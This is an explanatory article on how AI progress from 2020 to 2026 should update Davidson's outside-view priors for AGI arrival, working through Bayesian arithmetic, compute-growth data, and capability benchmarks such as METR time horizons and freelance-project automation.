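# How far AI progress since 2020 should move outside-view estimates of when AGI arrives

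## What is an outside-view prior for AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Building it has been a central aim of AI research since the field began in 1956, and people have long disagreed about when it will arrive. Some forecasters look at what current systems can do, what they still can't, and how fast the gap is closing. Others deliberately ignore those details and ask how long comparable projects have taken. The best-known forecasts of this second kind date from 2020 to 2022, before AI systems could reason at length or work unattended for hours, so it is an open question how far the progress since then should move them.

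Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how the forecaster defines it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

Claims that AGI is already here have the same problem. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI met some older definitions several years ago. The definition at the top of this section is demanding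 because it requires breadth and also includes a condition on cost. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench. Those results look too uneven to meet the definition's standard of "virtually any cognitive task".

### Inside view and outside view

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he came to distinguish two ways of forecasting. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of work, each member privately estimated how long the draft would take to finish, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could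 think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He already knew this when he gave his own estimate, which was in line with everyone else's. The team took eight more years to finish the book.

The team's own estimates took the inside view, which relies on details of the case at hand, such as the chapters already written and those still to come. Fox's recollection of other teams supplied the outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. Kahneman calls the accuracy of that forecast a fluke. He argues only that a forecaster can learn roughly where the answer lies from a well-chosen class of similar cases, and he treats this as a starting point. Fox judged the team slightly below average, so the right forecast was slightly worse than the other teams' record.

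Such a starting point is called a prior, the probability a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. A prior for AGI is harder to find than one for textbooks. No earlier project has built an AGI, so forecasters can't draw on past cases as Fox did and have to decide which other undertakings are similar enough to count.

### The isolated forecaster

The main attempt to set such a prior is Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published in 2021. Davidson begins by imagining someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one short message a year. Each message gives the number of AI researchers and the amount of computing power used in AI research, and adds that AGI has not yet arrived. What probability should this person assign, in 2021, to AGI arriving by a given date?

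The isolated forecaster has never heard of a chess program or a chatbot. They do know that a serious scientific field is trying to build AGI, that such fields have often reached very ambitious goals within decades, and that inventions on this scale are nonetheless rare. Davidson turns that state of knowledge into a rule. After N failed trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{1}{N+m}$$

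A trial is one unit of effort toward AGI, which in the simplest version is a calendar year. The first-trial probability, 1/m, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. The start-time is the date from which the forecaster counts failures. Davidson mostly uses 1956, and a later date would raise the estimate because fewer failures would be counted.

The rule follows from assuming that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p. The forecaster weights each possible value of p in proportion to $(1-p)^{m-2}$, which gives p an average of 1/m. A trial fails with probability 1 − p, so each failure multiplies the weights by 1 − p and lowers the average, first to 1/(m + 1), then to 1/(m + 2), and so on. The initial weights are equivalent to having seen exactly one success in m imaginary trials before the real ones began.

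With m = 300, the value Davidson settles on, the chance of AGI in 1957 is 1 in 300. By the end of 2020, after 64 years without AGI, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364. The probability of still having no AGI by the end of 2036 is the product of the chances of failure in each of the next 16 years. Most terms cancel, leaving 363/379, or 95.8%, so the probability of AGI by then is 4.2%.

In this calculation, sixty-four years of failure to build AGI lower the yearly chance of success by less than a fifth. Davidson argues that failure so far can't by itself justify a probability much below 5% of AGI by 2036, and that anyone who goes lower on outside-view grounds must have thought from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

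### Choosing the first-trial probability

The choice of m therefore matters a great deal. The oldest version of the rule, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, amounts to m = 2. Laplace used it to estimate the chance that the sun will not rise tomorrow. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recounts that he took the Earth to be 5,000 years old and put the chance at 1 in 1,826,215. That figure is for someone who knows only the record of past sunrises. Laplace added that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident that it will.

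Laplace's version gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurd for any very ambitious project. The result also depends on the unit of time, since counting months instead of years as trials raises the ten-year figure to 99%. Davidson avoids both problems by setting the first-trial probability from the record of comparable efforts over a stated period, so that a shorter trial gets a smaller chance. He calls the result a "semi-informative" prior.

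Davidson draws on four groups of comparable cases, or reference classes. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to develop. He lists 11 past successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, he discounts it and cautiously estimates a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of effort, which gives the 1/300 figure.

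The other classes mostly set upper limits on the probability. Davidson counts only two cases of technology transforming work and society, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. After allowing for the faster pace of modern technology, he gets a ceiling of about 1/130 a year. Other transformative technologies that scientists are now pursuing suggest a ceiling of around 1/100 a year, because a higher probability for each would imply far more breakthroughs than people have reason to expect. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year, though Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

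These arguments don't settle the first-trial probability. Davidson prefers a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, but he considers all the arguments behind it fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. Starting from 1956, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means even odds of success within 299 years, or by about 2255. An estimate of 100 years, or 1,000, would not have been obviously wrong in 1956. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the framework, says that the framework depends very heavily on this input. A fourth input, which sets how quickly failures lower the estimate, matters much less. Halving it lowers the 4.2% only to 3.6%.

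### The published estimates

So far every year has counted the same, however much research took place in it. Davidson's summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, describes two ways to count research effort. A research field typically grows by about 4% a year, so the first method treats each 4% growth in the number of AI researchers as one trial. In Davidson's preferred data, the number grew by 11% a year, which makes nearly three trials a year. The second method treats each 20% rise in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems as one trial. Both inputs were growing fast, so both methods count more trials before 2036 and give a higher probability of AGI by then.

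| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036, trials as calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| AGI by 2036, trials as growth in researchers | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| AGI by 2036, trials as growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| AGI by 2036, combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100, combined | 5% | 20% | 35% |

For his combined central estimate, Davidson initially gives each method a weight of 30% and reserves the last 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifts weight away from the methods that gave the highest probabilities of AGI by 2020. The resulting probability of AGI is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, so AGI becomes more likely than not only after 2100.

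Inside-view work from the same period gave shorter timelines. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, contrasts Davidson's forecast with one that his colleague Ajeya Cotra made in 2020 from an explicit model of how AI might develop. Cotra estimated a 15% probability of "transformative" AI by 2036. That term means AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, which is not quite the same as AGI.

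Davidson offers his outside-view numbers as a starting point that evidence about the technology can move up or down, and he warns readers not to take them as a final view. They leave out how capable AI systems are compared with AGI and how quickly the field is improving, which he concedes is the most important evidence for some people. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems of the day fell so far short of AGI.

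### How evidence moves a prior

The tool for moving it is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 8% is odds of 8 to 92. In this form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, the rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

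The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* gives the example of a drug test in a population where 3% of people use heroin. The test comes out positive for 95% of users and, by mistake, for 10% of everyone else. Before a randomly chosen person is tested, the odds that this person is a user are 3 to 97, or about 0.03. A positive result multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 95 divided by 10, or 9.5. The new odds are about 0.29, which is a probability of 23%. The test is right at least nine times in ten, but a person who tests positive probably isn't a user, because users are so rare in the population.

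In the AGI case, "AGI arrives by the end of 2036" replaces "this person is a user", and AI progress replaces the test result. To raise Davidson's 8% to even odds, the progress would have to be 11.5 times as probable if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. If it is only twice as probable, the 8% becomes 15%. Impressive results can therefore be weak evidence, if they would have been nearly as likely with AGI still 50 years off. Bayes' rule doesn't supply this ratio. The University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* explains that the rule removes subjectivity from how a probability "should be updated in light of new information", but not from the probabilities that a person feeds in.

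In 2021 a forecaster could postpone this second step without losing much, but the evidence Davidson set aside has since become abundant. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to score AI systems against human abilities in ten areas of cognition. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27% on this measure and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57%. The AGI Society reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions. The isolated forecaster learns only that research inputs have grown and that AGI has not arrived, so they count every trial since 2020 as another failure and slightly lower the chance they give the next one of succeeding.

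## What happens to the prior if only time and effort are counted?

Davidson's rule is a time-invariant prior. It assigns every trial the same unknown chance of success, so the only evidence that can update it is non-arrival, the fact that nobody has yet built AGI. By the end of 2026, the isolated forecaster has six more years of non-arrival to update on.

### Six more years without AGI

The terms of Davidson's calculation cancel in the same way for any number of trials. After N failures, the chance that the next k trials all fail is (N + m − 1)/(N + m + k − 1). Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

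$$\frac{k}{N+m+k-1}$$

With m = 300, the probability of AGI by 2036 was 16/379, or 4.2%, at the end of 2020, after 64 failures and with 16 years left. At the end of 2026, after 70 failures and with 10 years left, it is 10/379, or 2.6%. For a forecaster who started with a first-trial probability of 1/100, it falls from 8.9% to 5.6%. The denominator doesn't change, because each year that passes without AGI adds one failure and leaves one fewer year to go. The probability of AGI by a fixed date therefore falls in a straight line, and by the end of 2028 the 2036 figure will be exactly half what it was in 2020. In 2021, Davidson found that ruling out AGI until the end of 2028 also roughly halved his combined estimate for 2036. More distant dates are less affected. Counting calendar years, the probability of AGI by 2100 has fallen only from 18.1% to 16.7%.

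Nearly all of the fall comes from the shorter window. Six years without AGI are weak evidence to a forecaster who expected to wait for centuries, so the chance of AGI in the next year has fallen only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. Over a full 16 years, to the end of 2042, the probability is still 4.2%. The six years do push back the date by which AGI is more likely than not, from 2383 to 2395, or two years for every year that passes.

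The record of failures also limits how high the estimate can go. Since m can't be less than 1, the formula never gives more than k/(N + k), which is now 10/80, or 12.5%. Laplace's version, which gave 20% at the end of 2020, gives 12% at the end of 2026. Even someone who thinks AGI looked easy in 1956 can't get above 12.5% without starting the count later.

All of this counts 2021 to 2026 as failed trials, which OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra would contradict. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) reports that the company's long-standing goal is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For anyone who accepts that as AGI and thinks Astra qualifies, a trial has succeeded and there is nothing left to forecast. Davidson's definition is more demanding, and the evidence so far suggests that no system has met it. In November 2026 the research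 institute Epoch AI tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, none of them met the standard it sets for an employee.

### How far computing power outran the forecast

Counting trials by effort instead of years requires up-to-date growth figures. If the number of AI researchers has kept growing at the 11% a year that Davidson assumed, the researcher-based estimate falls from 8% to 5%, in the same proportion as the calendar-based one. Computing power has grown much faster than assumed, so the estimate based on it needs new growth figures.

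The largest training run in 2020 was for OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Davidson estimates that it took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) and cost about $4.6 million. In his central case, the price of computing falls 100-fold by 2036 and spending on the largest system reaches $1 billion by the same year. Together these imply a run of about 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2036, with training compute multiplying by a little under 1.9 each year until then.

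Actual growth since 2020 has been about 5 times a year for frontier language models, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows growth of 4.4 times a year for notable models since 2010.

Comparing single record-breaking runs gives a slightly lower rate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for GPT-6 Astra. That is about 3,300 times GPT-3's total, or growth of slightly less than 4 times a year. Epoch AI's factor for the whole period is about 10,000, but it tracks the five largest models together, and GPT-3 was unusually large for its time. Even using the lower figure, training compute has doubled about four-fifths as many times in six years as Davidson's central case projected for sixteen. His full report includes a conservative case in which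 the largest run of 2036 costs only $100 million. That implies about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Astra passed ten years early.

Most of the gap comes from spending. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that training costs had been growing by 2 to 3 times a year, which would take the largest models past $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI now estimates 3.5 times a year. Prices have also improved somewhat faster than Davidson expected. AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, while a 100-fold fall in price over 16 years requires only 33% a year.

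Companies' total spending is larger still. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That sum can't go into Davidson's formula because it isn't comparable with the cost of one training run, but it makes a $1 billion run look like a modest assumption for 2036. Davidson called the assumption conservative at the time, and his high-end case went up to $100 billion.

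### More chances ahead, more failures behind

Growth of 4.5 times a year, between Epoch AI's two rates, amounts to about eight of Davidson's trials a year, where each trial is a 20% increase. His central case gives between three and four.

Doubling the number of trials doesn't double the probability, because faster growth also means that more trials have already failed. Davidson's 20% figure comes from treating a 1% rise in researchers as worth a 5% rise in computing power. He bases this ratio loosely on OpenAI's finding that, after seven years of better algorithms, an image-recognition task needed 44 times less computing power. If the ratio were one to one, any given stretch of growth would contain five times as many trials, but his estimate for the $100 million case would rise only from 7% to 13%, since most of the extra trials lie in the past.

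The same thing happens when the data since 2020 go into the formula. Davidson starts the count from the computing power that $1 could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of a calculation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude (a factor of 100 billion) and spending on the largest run had gone from $1 to $4.6 million. That makes 223 rises of 20%, all of them failures. Getting from there to a $1 billion run in 2036 takes another 55, so with m = 300 the probability of AGI by 2036 was 55/577, or 9.5%. (Davidson's published figure for computing power is 15%, because he averages this method with others that give higher results, some of them by starting the count much later.)

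There were about 45 more trials between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra. The forecaster of 2020 would have given an 8% chance that AGI would arrive during one of them, so the fact that it didn't is only mildly surprising. This lowers the chance of AGI in each further trial from 1 in 523 to 1 in 568, a fall of 8%. When trials are calendar years, the fall is less than 2%.

What this does to the 2036 estimate depends on how much growth is still to come:

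| Growth in the largest training run | Trials left at end of 2026 | AGI by 2036, as of end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, as of end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches Davidson's $1 billion case in 2036 | 10 | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| Reaches Davidson's $100 billion case in 2036 | 35 | 13.3% | 5.8% |
| 4.5 times a year to 2030, then 1.49 times | 46 | 14.8% | 7.5% |
| 4.5 times a year to 2036 | 82 | 19.6% | 12.6% |

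The first row is too low because growth would have to almost stop. The last row is very hard to believe, because ten more years of growth at 4.5 times a year would mean a training run over three million times the size of Astra's. Even if chips kept improving by 49% a year, the cost of the largest run would rise from around $1 billion to tens of trillions of dollars, a large share of the world's yearly output.

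The third row seems the most reasonable of the four. Epoch AI expects current trends to last until 2030, and after that the row is based on flat spending and continued growth in computing power per dollar. But Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer, unless developers make up for it with more chips. Longer runs account for about a third of the increase in scale since 2018.

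On that path, a forecaster who had known in 2020 how fast computing power would grow would have said 14.8% instead of 9.5%, about five percentage points higher. Six years without AGI at that pace then lower the figure by about seven points to 7.5%, slightly below where it started. This is a smaller proportional drop than in the calendar-year estimate, which lost more than a third of its value. The estimate would end up higher than in 2020 only if growth continued at full speed well into the 2030s, and then by just three points.

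The choice of first-trial probability matters more than any of this. On the same path, a forecaster with m = 100 goes from 14.6% to 11.1%, and one with m = 1,000 goes from 4.3% to 3.5%. The first forecaster's estimate was more than three times the second's before the boom, and it still is.

Combining several methods, as Davidson does, doesn't make much difference either. The computing-power method gave AGI a higher probability of arriving by now than the calendar method did, so it loses weight, but only a little. A forecaster who weighted the two equally in 2020 would now give the calendar method about 52% and the computing-power method about 48%.

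### What growth in inputs leaves out

The estimate falls partly because the rule assumes that each failure makes the next trial look less promising. A forecaster who thinks AGI will very probably exist by some point should reason differently, since each failure brings that point closer. Davidson describes a prior of this kind, which spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP and keeps 20% for anything beyond. The lower end is roughly the computation needed to run a human brain for two weeks, and the upper end is a colleague's estimate of all the computation done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution.

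Under this prior, the chance that the next tenfold increase would produce AGI was 4.5% in 2020. By the time of GPT-6 Astra it had risen to 5.3%, because the same 80% was spread over fewer remaining tenfold increases. The probability of AGI by 2036 was 19% on the $1 billion path as seen in 2020, and it is again 19% at the end of 2026 on the path in the table's third row. So an estimate based only on inputs doesn't have to fall, but keeping this one level took both a change of prior and much faster growth. The change also adds assumptions about brains and evolution that Davidson calls highly speculative and admits depart somewhat from the spirit of his project.

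The size of the largest training run is also a rough measure of effort. Davidson would have preferred the total computing power used in AI research, which was harder to measure. The difference has since become more important. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies have put a lot of their computing power into experiments to find better training methods. It notes that xAI's Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A count of record runs includes Grok 4 but leaves out the research that made the smaller models as good. A broader measure would also grow more slowly. The world's AI computing capacity rose 2.6 times in the latest year that Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports, which would make about five trials instead of eight.

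Even with a better measure of effort, the forecaster wouldn't know what the effort had produced. If the 10²⁷ calculations behind GPT-6 Astra had yielded a model no better than GPT-3, the isolated forecaster would have received the same message at the end of 2026 and given the same 7.5%.

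## What has AI achieved since 2020?

GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than GPT-3, which drew attention in 2020 mainly because it could write plausible paragraphs. As of the end of 2026, the best models can finish programming tasks that take a skilled person about a week, and AI has helped prove some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. These models still show poor judgment in work where nobody can quickly check the answer. Much of the improvement came from larger training runs and, since 2024, from training that teaches models to reason at length before they answer.

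### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in a huge body of text. Its error measures how badly it predicts. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained many models of different sizes and found that the error fell along a smooth curve as they added computing power, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For computing power C, spent as efficiently as possible, they found

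$$\text{error} \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error in predicting text by about 11%. Because this trend was regular, developers could estimate how well a much larger model would perform before paying to train it.

Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra computing power on larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they described the error L with the formula

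$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and the other letters are constants that they fitted to the data. They concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion word fragments. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large but had used the same computing power on far less text.

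Since then, training with more computing power and data has consistently improved performance, Epoch AI reports. But a steady fall in prediction error doesn't produce a steady gain in every skill. According to Epoch AI, as models become more capable, their scores on a typical benchmark (a standard set of test problems) follow an S-shaped curve. Scores barely move at first, then climb, then level off near 100%.

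Developers have also found ways to improve models besides training them on text. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks* (early 2026) estimates that progress from training on text is perhaps two to three times slower than AI progress as a whole.

### Reasoning models

The most important of these other methods is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method for training such models with reinforcement learning.

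DeepSeek gave an ordinary language model problems with known answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model wrote several attempts at each problem, and a simple program checked the final answers. DeepSeek then adjusted the model to make attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Nobody showed this version how to reason. Over thousands of rounds, its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and to go back and try another approach. Its success rate on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

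A reasoning model also does better when it has more time to work on a problem, so developers can now improve performance after training as well as during it. The extra work takes a lot of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in the latest year.

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or when the answer takes a long time to come in. Deciding what to research next is one example.

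### Longer and longer software tasks

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR paid professionals to attempt most of its software tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the probability p that the model completes a task of length t is

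$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

The time horizon is h, the task length at which p is one half. The constant b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes how hard the work is, not how long the AI runs, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
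| o3 | April 2025 | nearly 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The first three figures come from a review on the blog emptysqua.re, and the GPT-5 figure comes from METR. The figures for the two Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. The last figure comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites the news site The Information on METR's November 2026 update.

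Getting from two seconds to 50 minutes took six years, or one doubling about every seven months. Getting from 50 minutes to a 40-hour work week took 19 months, or one doubling about every three and a half months. Faisal gives METR's current doubling time as 3.6 months. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period from 2019 (METR 2026).

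The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

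The longest time horizons are also the least certain. For Opus 4.6, METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 of the tasks were longer than eight hours, and Cotra reports that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a new set that includes much longer tasks.

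Multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy stretch in early 2025, so the rapid doublings since then came on the harder part of the scale.

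METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of earlier work and have results that a program can grade. METR compares them to work for a new hire or freelancer, and says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a day of an experienced professional's job. METR expects horizons for other kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

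AI agents can do far more than METR's figures suggest on software tasks that are especially easy to check. Redwood Research estimated that in March 2026 the 50% horizon for such tasks was between a month and several years, provided they needed few new ideas. An agent can write its own tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat this until its budget runs out, so it can recover from most mistakes. Redwood Research tried this on two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was low quality. On a hard AI research task that was just as easy to check but depended more on good ideas, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress.

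Cotra doubts that the time horizon will remain a useful measure for much longer tasks. People usually divide a year of work into pieces of a few weeks or less, so an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of almost any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a large project well is itself a long task.

### An index of many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more than software. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks because a single one is of little use once the best models score close to 100%. The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on how far the model's overall capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates capability and difficulty together from all the results, which puts old and new models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks.

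The index has an arbitrary scale, on which Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the 36 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra would amount to about seven doublings.

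In Epoch AI's analysis, the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, although its estimated start is five months before OpenAI released o1.

The index has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks it is built from. Almost all of them consist of narrow problems with checkable answers, and Epoch AI warns that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index, which can't fully correct for it.

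### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark that comes closer to paid work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, worth a combined $144,000, that paid professionals have already completed. According to The Decoder, human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they consider the AI's work at least as good.

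The best agent managed 2.5% at launch, or six of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 less than eight months later, with help from better software for running the agents. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects.

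The same announcement gives GPT-6 Astra about 21%. Astra leads Fable 5.1 on the ECI, but Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many freelance projects as Astra, so similar benchmark scores don't guarantee similar results on paid work. These projects are complete pieces of work, but a freelancer's whole job also includes finding clients, agreeing on what they want and dealing with their complaints.

### Mathematics

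In 2026 AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) notes that anyone can verify it very quickly. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours and that a computer has checked the proof. In October, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, then withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later over a sign error. In November mathematicians working with AI proved the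 Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning because proofs, though hard to find, are comparatively easy to check.

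### Work that is hard to check

Results are much weaker on ordinary professional work. Even the two models with the highest ECI scores fell short of the standard for an employee when Epoch AI tested them on its own work tasks in November (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Of the results here, this comes closest to testing whether AI can do a whole job, though it covers only one small research organisation.

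The November update to METR's time horizons also included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Judging which research is worth doing seems to be especially difficult for AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50% on average, but with only 92 pairs a guesser could quite easily score ten points above or below that, so 60% is weak evidence of any skill. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near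 chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

Redwood Research found the same weakness when it tried to automate small safety research projects. Agents could complete a day's to a few weeks' worth of straightforward work, but the biggest obstacle was that they made somewhat bad choices or wrongly concluded that a result was good. Redwood Research suggests that judgment comes mainly from training on text or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and that it doesn't transfer well between fields.

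Models also have trouble with some things that people learn on the job. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that they struggled to get better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, though the strongest current models have come out since. Models are getting better at using ordinary computer programs but are still unreliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use.

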